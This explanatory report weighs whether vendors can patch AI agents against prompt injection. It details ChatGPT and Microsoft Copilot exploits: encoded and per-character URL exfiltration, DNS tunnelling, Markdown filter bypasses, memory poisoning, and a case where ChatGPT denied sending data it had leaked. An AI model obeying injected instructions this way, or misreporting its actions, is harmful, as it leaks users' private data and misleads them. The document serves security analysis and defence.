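# Can vendors patch AI agents as fast as new attacks appear, and who carries the remaining risk?

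## What a patch can and cannot close in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can read data and take actions for a user. The model itself only produces text. Software around it turns parts of that text into actions, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or sending a message, then returns the results to the model as text and repeats the cycle until the task is done. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies list the usual parts of such a system: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning routine. They say each part gives attackers another way in. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks (CISA, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with products whose purpose is to work on company email.

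The weakness here is prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions in content an agent reads so that it will do something its user did not ask for. Vendors patch the cases that researchers report. Whether patches can keep up with new attacks depends on what a patch can close, which is easiest to see in an ordinary office task.

### A mailbox summary that leaks

Suppose an accounting firm buys an assistant from a software company and links it to its staff's mailboxes. The software company is the vendor, which builds and supplies the agent. The accounting firm is the deployer, which uses the agent with its own data, accounts and staff. The link to the mailboxes is a connector. One morning an employee asks the assistant to summarize the new mail.

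The assistant's software fetches thirty messages through the connector. It then joins the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request and the messages into one input for the model. Twenty-nine of the messages come from clients and colleagues, but one comes from a stranger and includes, among plausible business talk, a paragraph asking the assistant to look up a client's tax file and send the details to an outside web address. If the model then outputs a command to do so, the software carries it out. The employee sees an ordinary summary, and the stranger has the tax file. Security people call this exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who should not have it.

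The chain of steps from the stranger's email to the arrival of the tax file is an exploit path specific to this product. Other paths lead to the same harm. The stranger could have put the paragraph in a calendar invitation or a shared document, and the data could have left in a reply or in a link for the employee to click. A variant is a new path of a known kind, often one that works around an earlier fix. An attack class includes all the attacks that exploit the same underlying weakness, whatever their wording or channel. A patch is any change by the vendor that closes an exploit path, whether in code, settings, filters or the model. If the assistant runs on the vendor's machines, the patch can be a server-side fix, which the accounting firm does not have to install. Some flaws also receive a CVE, a public identifier that vendors and customers can use to track them.

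OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) contains a real email of this type, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and it claims that the assistant already has authority to process employee records. In testing, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim) was 50% when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees. That figure is for this one wording of the user's request.

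*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user tricks the model into saying something its maker forbids. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss the problem as an embarrassment for the model's maker that doesn't concern them.

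### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The employee's request and the stranger's paragraph are both part of this sequence. Vendors add labels to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source of text from how it sounds, even when the label contradicts this.

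In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". He was disputing the comparison many web developers make between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection is an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's input straight into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL where the site expects a surname can get the database to run it.

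Parameterised queries prevent the whole class of SQL injection attacks where developers use them. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the visitor's surname belongs, and the database engine fixes the query's structure. The surname arrives separately and can only fill the placeholder, so the engine cannot treat anything the visitor types as a command. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that a decade of compromises led to better defaults, which made the flaw rare on websites.

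A language model has nothing that corresponds to the placeholder. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model may act on it because the CV and the recruiter's criteria reach it in the same form. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide privileges that a less privileged user tricks into using them for him. David C thinks that developers cannot repair this one as they can an ordinary confused deputy, and that they should aim to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

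David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a remedy like the one for SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof, but the people best placed to dispute it mostly don't. Willison named the flaw after SQL injection because he sees the same underlying problem in both, the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, yet he still writes that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability. OpenAI also considers a full solution unlikely. Willison and David C disagree only about whether the analogy helps or misleads.

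### The lethal trifecta

If the model cannot reliably distinguish the employee's request from the stranger's, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate externally. The accounting firm's assistant meets the first two through the mailbox alone, because the inbox holds both the clients' letters and the stranger's email. People overlook the third condition. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link that the user might click.

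By June 2025 he had listed seventeen cases of this exploit, the earliest from April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but the same three conditions kept appearing in new products for more than two years.

Willison adds that prompt fixes do little for customers who combine tools themselves. He is referring to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools from different sources to an assistant. A vendor can secure its own mail connector but may not know that a customer is using it alongside a web tool.

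The trifecta addresses data theft, but prompt injection can do other harm. The six agencies describe an attacker using a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems to modify contracts and approve payments, which doesn't require any data to leave the company. The rule may be too lenient even for theft. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the software-security body OWASP and works for the security firm Pillar Security. Fogel recommended Meta's version of the trifecta, the "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session without human approval. He also cautioned that researchers had already made attacks work with only two. The article does not identify that research, and Fogel's employer has a commercial interest in the subject, so his caution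 is best read as a reason not to assume that two properties are safe.

### Four kinds of repair

The most common repair in Willison's list is to block one path. The vendor of the mailbox assistant might stop it from loading images from unknown web addresses. Ordinary software enforces the block, so that path stays closed however the stranger words the email. The reply, the clickable link and the calendar invitation remain open. Attackers can also get round a narrow block with a close variant of the blocked path. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes how the discoverers of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used such variants to get round a filter and several blocked paths. Blocking every way out would amount to removing the capability altogether, but the vendor would have to know that its list of ways out is complete.

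A vendor can also filter content by placing a classifier in front of the model to reject messages that look like attacks. This helps across many attack paths but does not close any of them. David C is wary of any filter that looks for known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. OpenAI says that such classifiers do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one becomes as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The agencies recommend input controls but claim only that the controls "partially mitigate" common risks.

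Repeated attempts can beat a filter that stops 95% of attacks, which is why Willison calls that rate a failing grade. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends twenty different emails has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and failed ones leave traces. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, so he advises deployers to log failed tool calls. Good monitoring therefore makes a filter more useful than its catch rate suggests, but an attack can still get through.

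A vendor can retrain the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. OpenAI says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows of fail because this training leads the agent to refuse, but it publishes no rate. How far the benefit extends depends on what the model has learned, and Ye and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The model may recognise familiar types of attack, in which case an unfamiliar type gets through. Or it may recognise that text came from a web page or an email, and so disregard any command in it, however phrased. Training that reliably produced the second ability could stop all attacks that place commands in such text, but Ye and colleagues read the existing evidence as showing mostly the first.

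The remaining repair is to remove or restrict a capability. This is an action-level defence, meaning a safeguard outside the model that limits what the agent may do, whatever text it has read. David C wants designers to put their main effort here. He approvingly quotes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, while the assistant handles a stranger's email, it could do only what the firm would let the stranger do. OpenAI uses a milder restriction called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and which then asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

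Restricting what an agent can do is the only repair that can close off a whole class of harms today. An assistant that cannot send anything out cannot leak the tax file, even if the stranger's paragraph takes full control of it, but it can still produce a false summary. The restriction also has to be the right one. Fogel described attacks in which a list of permitted commands made exploitation easier because it already included the commands the attacker needed. Restrictions also make an assistant less useful, since one that cannot send mail cannot reply to any.

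### Who holds what is left

Some residual risk remains after all these repairs. Residual risk is the expected harm once the vendor's and the deployer's safeguards are in place: the probability of each kind of incident multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over the kinds. Filters and retraining mostly lower the probabilities. The size of the loss depends a good deal on the deployer, who decides which mailboxes to connect and what the agent may do in them. The six agencies say that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. David C tells those who own the risk that prompt injection will remain a risk, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate it.

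The European standards body ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets separate duties for "Developers", who create or adapt a system, and "System Operators", who embed it in their infrastructure. These roughly correspond to vendors and deployers, and ETSI notes that they can be the "providers" and "deployers" of the EU's AI Act. Developers must supply security patches "where possible". If they cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must take it into account in their own planning and inform their users. ETSI accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

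A software company that gives its own assistant to its staff is both vendor and deployer, and ETSI treats a business that creates and embeds its own model the same way. The accounting firm could also take on some of a provider's responsibilities if it altered the assistant.

### Three tests of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things, and a vendor may manage one of them while failing another.

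A vendor passes the timing test if it fixes each path before anyone exploits it. Server-side fixes help because one change protects every customer at once. Whether a fix came in time is harder to establish than the dates suggest. The agencies warn that when an agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation is therefore limited evidence that none occurred.

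Patching can also be judged by whether each new variant takes attackers more skill, labour or failed attempts than the last. If it does, a class of attack could stay open for ever and still matter less every year. The proper test uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, because a low success rate for last year's attack may show only that the defence recognises it. OpenAI's history is somewhat encouraging for vendors, since early attackers could put a blunt instruction in a Wikipedia article, whereas the 2025 email had to imitate office correspondence convincingly. But a page of office correspondence takes little effort to write, and this one worked half the time in testing.

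The closure test is the strictest because it requires that no variant of the attack class still works, including variants nobody has thought of yet. Parameterised queries pass it for SQL injection wherever developers use them. An agent with no outward channel would pass it for exfiltration but fail it for prompt injection as a whole, since an attacker could still decide what an employee reads in the agent's morning summary.

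## ChatGPT, 2025–2026: successive data-theft fixes and an optional restricted mode

Between September 2025 and November 2026, the security companies Radware and Check Point published five ways to get private data out of ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed each of them. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven more vulnerabilities and attack techniques in the same product, but these five are enough to show what each fix removed and what it left for the next attacker.

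Radware and Check Point both sell security products, so they benefit when customers doubt AI vendors' defences. This conflict of interest gives readers more reason to question their advice than their findings, most of which OpenAI or an intermediary confirmed.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The agent searches and reads for five to thirty minutes, then writes a report answering the user's question. If the user connects a Gmail account, the agent can search that too. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email to such a user could make the agent collect personal details from other messages and send them to an attacker. The theft would start when the user asked for a report on the day's mail. Security people call the attack "zero-click" because the user did not have to open the email or click on anything.

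The data left through the agent's own browsing tool. When a program requests a web page, the site's owner sees the full URL, including any employee's name and street address placed in it. Earlier attacks on assistants had mostly relied on images, which the user's browser fetched from the attacker's site. OpenAI already limited the URLs from which ChatGPT would load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research could open. The requests also came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer. If the accounting firm's assistant had leaked a tax file this way, the leak would not have passed through the firm's own network filters.

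The agent refused Radware's first instructions to send the data, one plain and several disguised. The researchers then tried to get it to use the browsing tool. This sometimes worked, but the requests often failed or arrived without the data. The attack worked reliably when they told the model to encode the details first, on the pretext that this would protect them. According to Radware, the model accepted the pretext, and the encoded data looked like a harmless string of characters to the later checks.

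Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests. OpenAI reports 50% for what seems to be the same attack, a restructuring email whose contents match the example Radware published. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware submitted a more reliable one the day after its first report and says many variations would have worked.

OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix the flaw, according to Radware's timeline. Radware reported it on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that receives vulnerability reports on behalf of software companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. News reports differ on the date of the fix. The Hacker News' *ShadowLeak Zero-Click Flaw Leaks Gmail Data via OpenAI ChatGPT Deep Research Agent* (2025) gives early August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left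 Gmail Data Vulnerable*, which relays a Bloomberg story, gives 3 September, but it is unclear whether that refers to the patch or to OpenAI's message about it.

### The rule against altering addresses, and ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, reports that OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses. The agent could open an address as it found it but would not add anything to it, even when explicitly told to. Radware does not say whether software enforced this rule or OpenAI had trained the model to follow it. ShadowLeak depended on writing stolen details into an address, which the rule prevented. The agent could still read a hostile email, follow its instructions and open the attacker's pages.

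ZombieAgent used only those remaining abilities. The attacker supplied a set of complete URLs, each standing for one character, and the agent opened them in the order that spelled out the data. The attacker could then read the data from their own server logs, even though the agent had never altered a URL.

The rule restricted what the agent could write, but the new attack leaked data through the agent's choice of which address to request. Choosing among 37 addresses (one for each of 26 letters, ten digits and a space) conveys log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, so a twenty-character name takes twenty requests where ShadowLeak needed one. The rule therefore reduced how much data each request could carry. It should also have made an attack easier for OpenAI to notice, since a burst of nearly identical requests is unusual for an assistant. But names, street addresses and account numbers are short enough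 to leak this way, and Radware again reports a success rate of 100%.

OpenAI's protection of ChatGPT's memory had a similar gap. The memory stores information about the user across conversations, so a hostile instruction stored there can keep working for weeks. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using connectors and the memory in the same chat, and from opening an attacker's address stored in the memory. Radware found that the first restriction applied only after a connector had been used, so a chat could still use the memory first and then a connector. A file the user shared could also plant entries in the memory. In Radware's demonstration, ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each new message.

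In a further demonstration, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same hostile message to each of them, so the attack could spread through an organisation. In another, which no rule about web addresses would prevent, the researchers changed a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led it to give misleading medical advice.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, eight days after publicly disclosing ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and forwarded the report to OpenAI. After Radware asked for an update, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again on 28 October. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report and 77 days after Bugcrowd confirmed it, so Bugcrowd's check explains very little of the delay.

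The two timelines cover the 181 days from 18 June to 16 December 2025. For at least 125 of those days, Radware had a working way to steal mail through ChatGPT that OpenAI had not yet fixed, even if the first fix, dated only to "early August", came on the first of the month. The news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues* calls the effort behind the bypass "modest". That is a journalist's judgement, but the second report came no more than eight weeks after the first fix, which supports it.

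### What OpenAI's link check guarantees

On 28 January 2026, six weeks after the ZombieAgent fix, OpenAI described a more general safeguard in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The company says it did not rely on a list of reputable sites because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that begins on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which users would learn to click away.

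The check instead tests whether the exact address was already public. OpenAI's crawler collects web addresses as a search engine does, and it has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent may load an address automatically only if it is in the crawler's index. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. An address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. ShadowLeak's addresses would have failed the check because the agent composed them from an employee's details.

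OpenAI claims one guarantee for this check, that it stops the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" (a URL is a web address). The guarantee does not cover a user who reads the warning and opens the link anyway, since that leak would not be quiet. It also covers only data in the address itself. ZombieAgent's addresses contained no user data, because the attack leaked it through the order in which the agent opened them. The check would have caught those addresses if they had never appeared on the public web, but the guarantee as worded does not cover what an attacker might infer from a series of public addresses. OpenAI also does not promise that the pages behind approved addresses are free of hostile instructions. It calls the whole matter "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix".

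The check may have been the December fix, but OpenAI does not mention ZombieAgent in its account of the check, and Radware does not say what the fix changed.

### A channel through domain-name lookups

The next published flaw was in how ChatGPT runs code, not in its browsing tool. ChatGPT can write code to analyse a user's files and run it in a container, a computing environment on OpenAI's servers that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a gap in that isolation. The container could not connect to a website, but it could still look up a website's name.

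Such lookups go through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use. A query for an unfamiliar name passes from server to server until it reaches one that answers for that domain. An attacker who controls that server can read the name, including any data placed in it. The answers can carry information back, so Check Point could also send commands to the container and run them there.

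The attack required the user to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps one that promised to unlock premium features, or to use a malicious custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured with their own instructions and shared). Check Point built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, the GPT gave an assessment, but the patient's name and the assessment also went to Check Point's server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

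Check Point thinks the model treated the container as unable to send data out, and so did not recognise the transfer as one that needed the user's consent. If so, training a model to refuse suspicious transfers would not have helped much here, because it can only refuse transfers it recognises.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem on its own, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point does not give the date of its report or the details of the fix. Attackers could still use malicious prompts and malicious GPTs with some other channel.

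Check Point also drew a commercial lesson, that organisations should add a security layer of their own (The Hacker News, 2026). In Verkkouutiset's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava haavoittuvuus, tietoja voitiin siirtää ulos ilman lupaa*, Check Point's head of research, Eli Smadja, calls for independent, layered protection between organisations and AI suppliers. Such a layer could screen prompts and uploads before they reach ChatGPT, but it could not have detected the leak itself, which ran from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's without touching the customer's network. Radware had made the same point about ShadowLeak.

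### A package store that all accounts shared

Code often needs extra software packages. OpenAI did not want its containers to fetch them from the internet, so it ran an internal package store that every container could use. Check Point Research published a report by Alexey Bukhteyev on a flaw in this arrangement on 8 September 2026, according to the listing in its *AI Research*.

Containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could not communicate with each other, but they could all reach the store. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could attach text to an item in the store, and any other container could read it. An attacker could therefore leave commands there from his own account and collect the results later.

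The victim's ChatGPT first needed an instruction to look in the store. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver it: a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. After that, a single ordinary message from the victim made ChatGPT reply and, in the same turn, fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account and pass it to the attacker's session. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* points out that the only visible trace was a small notice that read "Talked to Gmail". The victim might not have noticed it.

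The attacker collected the stolen mail inside ChatGPT, so it never travelled to an outside server, and a check on outgoing web addresses would have had no address to examine. A storage area inside the vendor's own network was enough to meet Willison's third condition for data theft, a way to communicate externally.

The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point completed its report. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken that instance of the store out of service, which closed this exploit path. Check Point warns that other AI platforms could have the same design. That is plausible, but Check Point does not report finding it in any particular product.

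### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to let customers turn off the riskiest features. It announced Lockdown Mode for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). On 4 June it extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small-business accounts that customers set up themselves.

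In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The mode disables Deep Research and Agent Mode, which carries out tasks on the web for the user. ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis or fetch images from the web, and users cannot give network access to the code it writes in its Canvas editor. On personal and small-business accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services and any action that would change something in them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026), connectors that use data already copied to OpenAI stayed available on those accounts at the June launch.

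These restrictions are an action-level defence, which OpenAI calls "deterministic". ShadowLeak could not have worked in this mode because it needed both Deep Research and a live request.

According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, hostile instructions can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. The mode does not guarantee that data cannot leak, and OpenAI attributes the remaining risk to enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. The mode does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

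Enterprise customers have more to decide because Lockdown Mode does not automatically switch off connected apps in workspaces that an administrator manages. Some companies cannot work without these apps, so the administrator chooses which ones remain and what ChatGPT may do in each. OpenAI advises against any use of untrusted apps, and against actions in trusted apps if an outsider might see the result. It rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk because reading does not send data out but does give ChatGPT data that an attacker might want.

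Suppose the accounting firm has such a workspace and keeps its calendar connected. If ChatGPT can edit an appointment that a client can see, an attacker posing as a client may be able to read whatever ChatGPT writes there. OpenAI has blocked the routes it controls through which data could leave, but the firm's administrator has to recognise that the calendar is another.

The mode is optional because it removes much of what people use ChatGPT for. In its February announcement, OpenAI says the mode is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users do not need it. The help page describes the intended users more broadly, as people and organisations that handle sensitive data. The accounting firm hardly fits the first description but clearly fits the second, so it would have to decide for itself whether protecting its clients' tax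 files justifies losing live research.

OpenAI takes the same approach to individual features. Alongside Lockdown Mode, it introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain network features whose risks, it says, the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI believes users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks, and it says it will remove a label once it considers the risk sufficiently reduced. The labels inform users of the risk, but they also make accepting it the user's choice.

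Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it stops data from leaving in a way that an attacker cannot defeat by persuading the model. He inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT, in its default settings, "does not provide robust protection against sufficiently determined data ...". He also quoted Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who wrote in response to the launch that the mode is "not meant for everyone", but that it is worth the loss of function for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

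Stuckey's statement is about who should switch the mode on and doesn't contradict Willison. The wording of the risk labels, if anything, supports Willison. His inference doesn't show how often an attack on the default settings would succeed, and a person whose mail nobody would go to any trouble to steal might reasonably leave the mode off. But these attacks can take little effort, which weakens the case for the default. Once Radware had developed ShadowLeak, it took one email per victim, and ZombieAgent could spread to people no attacker had chosen.

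### The bypass of Lockdown Mode

On 5 November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported that Check Point had found a way to bypass Lockdown Mode. The weakness was in ChatGPT's preview of web pages it writes. Because these pages can contain working code, OpenAI displays them in a sandbox that has no access to the application's data and cannot contact outside sites without the user's consent.

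OpenAI had blocked the page from opening a new window directly, but the sandbox's settings still allowed new windows to open outside the sandbox. Check Point found an indirect way to open one, and neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted what happened in it.

Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that the victim had to be using a custom GPT that the attacker had built. The Hacker News also lists malicious prompts and shared chats as possible starting points. The severity depended on the application. In ChatGPT Classic, an older desktop program that OpenAI will retire on 30 January 2027, the window opened without a click and the user's messages went to the attacker's server with no sign on the screen. Check Point also used the window to display a fake ChatGPT update, though the user would have had to click a link to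 download the malware.

On 18 September, OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible. Check Point then retested its technique and confirmed that it no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* notes that the fix was server-side.

A week before this disclosure, the firm Parameter Labs described another flaw in the same preview feature. A victim who opened an attacker's shared conversation and clicked the preview once could lose control of their account. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were distinct.

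The bypass does not show that Willison was wrong to prefer deterministic restrictions, because the restrictions on browsing and Deep Research did what OpenAI said they would. But OpenAI had to list the features through which data might leave, and it did not include the page preview. Until 18 September, users who had given up useful features for stronger protection had less of it than they had reason to think. It is not clear how long this had been the case.

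### Fix times and known exploitation

A dash in the table marks a date that the published accounts cited above do not give.

| Flaw | Reported to OpenAI | Fixed | Published | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | about 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | January 2026 | 81 days |
| DNS channel | – | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | – |
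| Shared package store | – | before publication | 8 September 2026 | – |
| Lockdown Mode bypass | – | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | – |

OpenAI fixed all five flaws before the researchers published them. Both sides deserve credit for that, but it only protects against attackers who wait for publication. Anyone who found ZombieAgent independently in October 2025 could have used it until mid-December. Only two fix times are known, too few to show a trend. Whether seven to twelve weeks is slow depends on what one expects of ordinary software, where fix times also vary widely.

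No real attackers are known to have exploited these flaws. PYMNTS reports that Radware's researchers saw no sign that anyone had used ShadowLeak. Verkkouutiset makes a slightly weaker claim about the DNS channel, that it was not widely used before the fix. An AI-generated OECD summary states that data was actually stolen, but none of the researchers' own accounts supports this.

No victims are known, but victims would be unlikely to notice the theft. Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, said of a compromised corporate account that "the company wouldn't even know information was leaving". OpenAI is better placed to check because the requests left from its own servers, but neither Radware's timelines nor Check Point's account of the DNS channel mentions a search of OpenAI's records for earlier misuse. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has passed the timing test.

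### New variants and ordinary software faults

Of the five entries in the table, only ZombieAgent clearly got round OpenAI's latest defence. Like ShadowLeak, it exploited the agent's willingness to follow instructions in a stranger's email and its ability to open the stranger's web pages, but it worked around the rule that had stopped ShadowLeak.

The DNS channel, the shared store and the page preview were faults in the software around the model: a gap in network isolation, a storage area that different customers could write to and read from, and a permission that should not have been there. Such faults also occur in software without a language model, and engineers can usually fix them permanently once they know about them, however attackers reword their prompts. The account takeover that Parameter Labs described was the same kind of fault, and it did not require the attacker to deceive the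 model.

The step from ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent is therefore the one strong piece of evidence in this sequence about whether patches keep up with prompt injection. The rest of the sequence shows that a large product under rapid development has bugs, and that OpenAI fixes them when it learns of them.

In practice, however, the separation is less clean. A container that can look up domain names does little harm while it runs only code that serves the user, but an attacker who can get the model to write the code can use those lookups to steal data. As long as that remains possible, a minor fault almost anywhere in the application can let data out. Retraining the model on attacks, as OpenAI does for its browser agent, may make the model harder to misdirect but does not fix these faults.

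The accounting firm cannot inspect OpenAI's containers or sandbox settings for such faults, but it can limit the data a misdirected assistant could reach. In Check Point's attack through the package store, what the attacker could steal depended on which services the victim had connected. eSecurity Planet recommends removing unneeded connections and choosing the "Always ask" setting, which requires ChatGPT to get the user's approval before a connected app performs an action.

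## Microsoft 365 Copilot: from EchoLeak to SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for companies that keep their mail and files with Microsoft. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats that the employee can open, adds the relevant passages to the model's input and writes an answer. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can email its employees. Researchers published two ways to steal data through Copilot, EchoLeak in June 2025 and SearchLeak in June 2026. Both attacks sent data out through the same kind of gap, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether a vendor's fix for one attack also stops the next.

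### Four safeguards that failed in turn

Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, found EchoLeak after about three months of studying how Copilot works (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The attacker emailed an employee and waited for the employee to ask Copilot about something the email appeared to cover. Copilot then retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. To make retrieval more likely, Aim Labs wrote one long email with sections on many common office topics and put the instructions for Copilot in each section.

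Microsoft used a classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it with an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. It also included an instruction not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not name its source.

The instructions told Copilot to choose the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a link to the attacker's site. Copilot's software removed outside links from answers, but only if they were written in the usual way. It missed links written in other ways that Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses, allows.

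An image can leak data without the click that a link needs, because the browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears. Microsoft's software should have removed external images too, but images written in the same alternative notation got past it.

As a last safeguard, the browser enforced a list of trusted addresses from which the Copilot page could load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address included in a request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data. Aim Labs had already found a similar service in SharePoint, but an attack through it worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation.

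Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft's blocks failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". Unpredictability explains the classifier's failure well enough, but the other blocks failed because of gaps in ordinary code and settings. An engineer could have found those gaps by reading the rules of Markdown and checking what each trusted service does with a URL.

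*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, presents the attack as the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a working commercial system. Willison saw it as an extended variant of attacks already familiar from a dozen products. Aim Labs makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile source or could extract only very restricted data. The thefts took place in Aim Labs' tests, and no one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company.

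### The time to a fix

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft first tried to fix it in April, but more security problems emerged in May, and Aim Labs held back its research until Microsoft had dealt with those too. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products before the flaw affected any customers and that "no customer action is required".

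Gruss put the repair time at five months, which he called very high for a flaw like this. He attributed part of that time to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May, which would make the repair time about four months. Even that is longer than OpenAI took to fix either of the two ChatGPT flaws whose fix times are known.

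### Which repairs only Microsoft could make

Reddy and Gujral recommend many repairs but do not divide them between Microsoft and its customers. The table divides them according to who runs each part of Copilot.

| Recommended repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Mark outside text in the model's input and tell the model not to obey it | Microsoft |
| Filter incoming text for attacks and untrusted links | Microsoft, with some help from the customer's own mail filter |
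| Train the model on examples of attacks | Microsoft |
| Check answers before display and remove links and images that policy does not permit | Microsoft |
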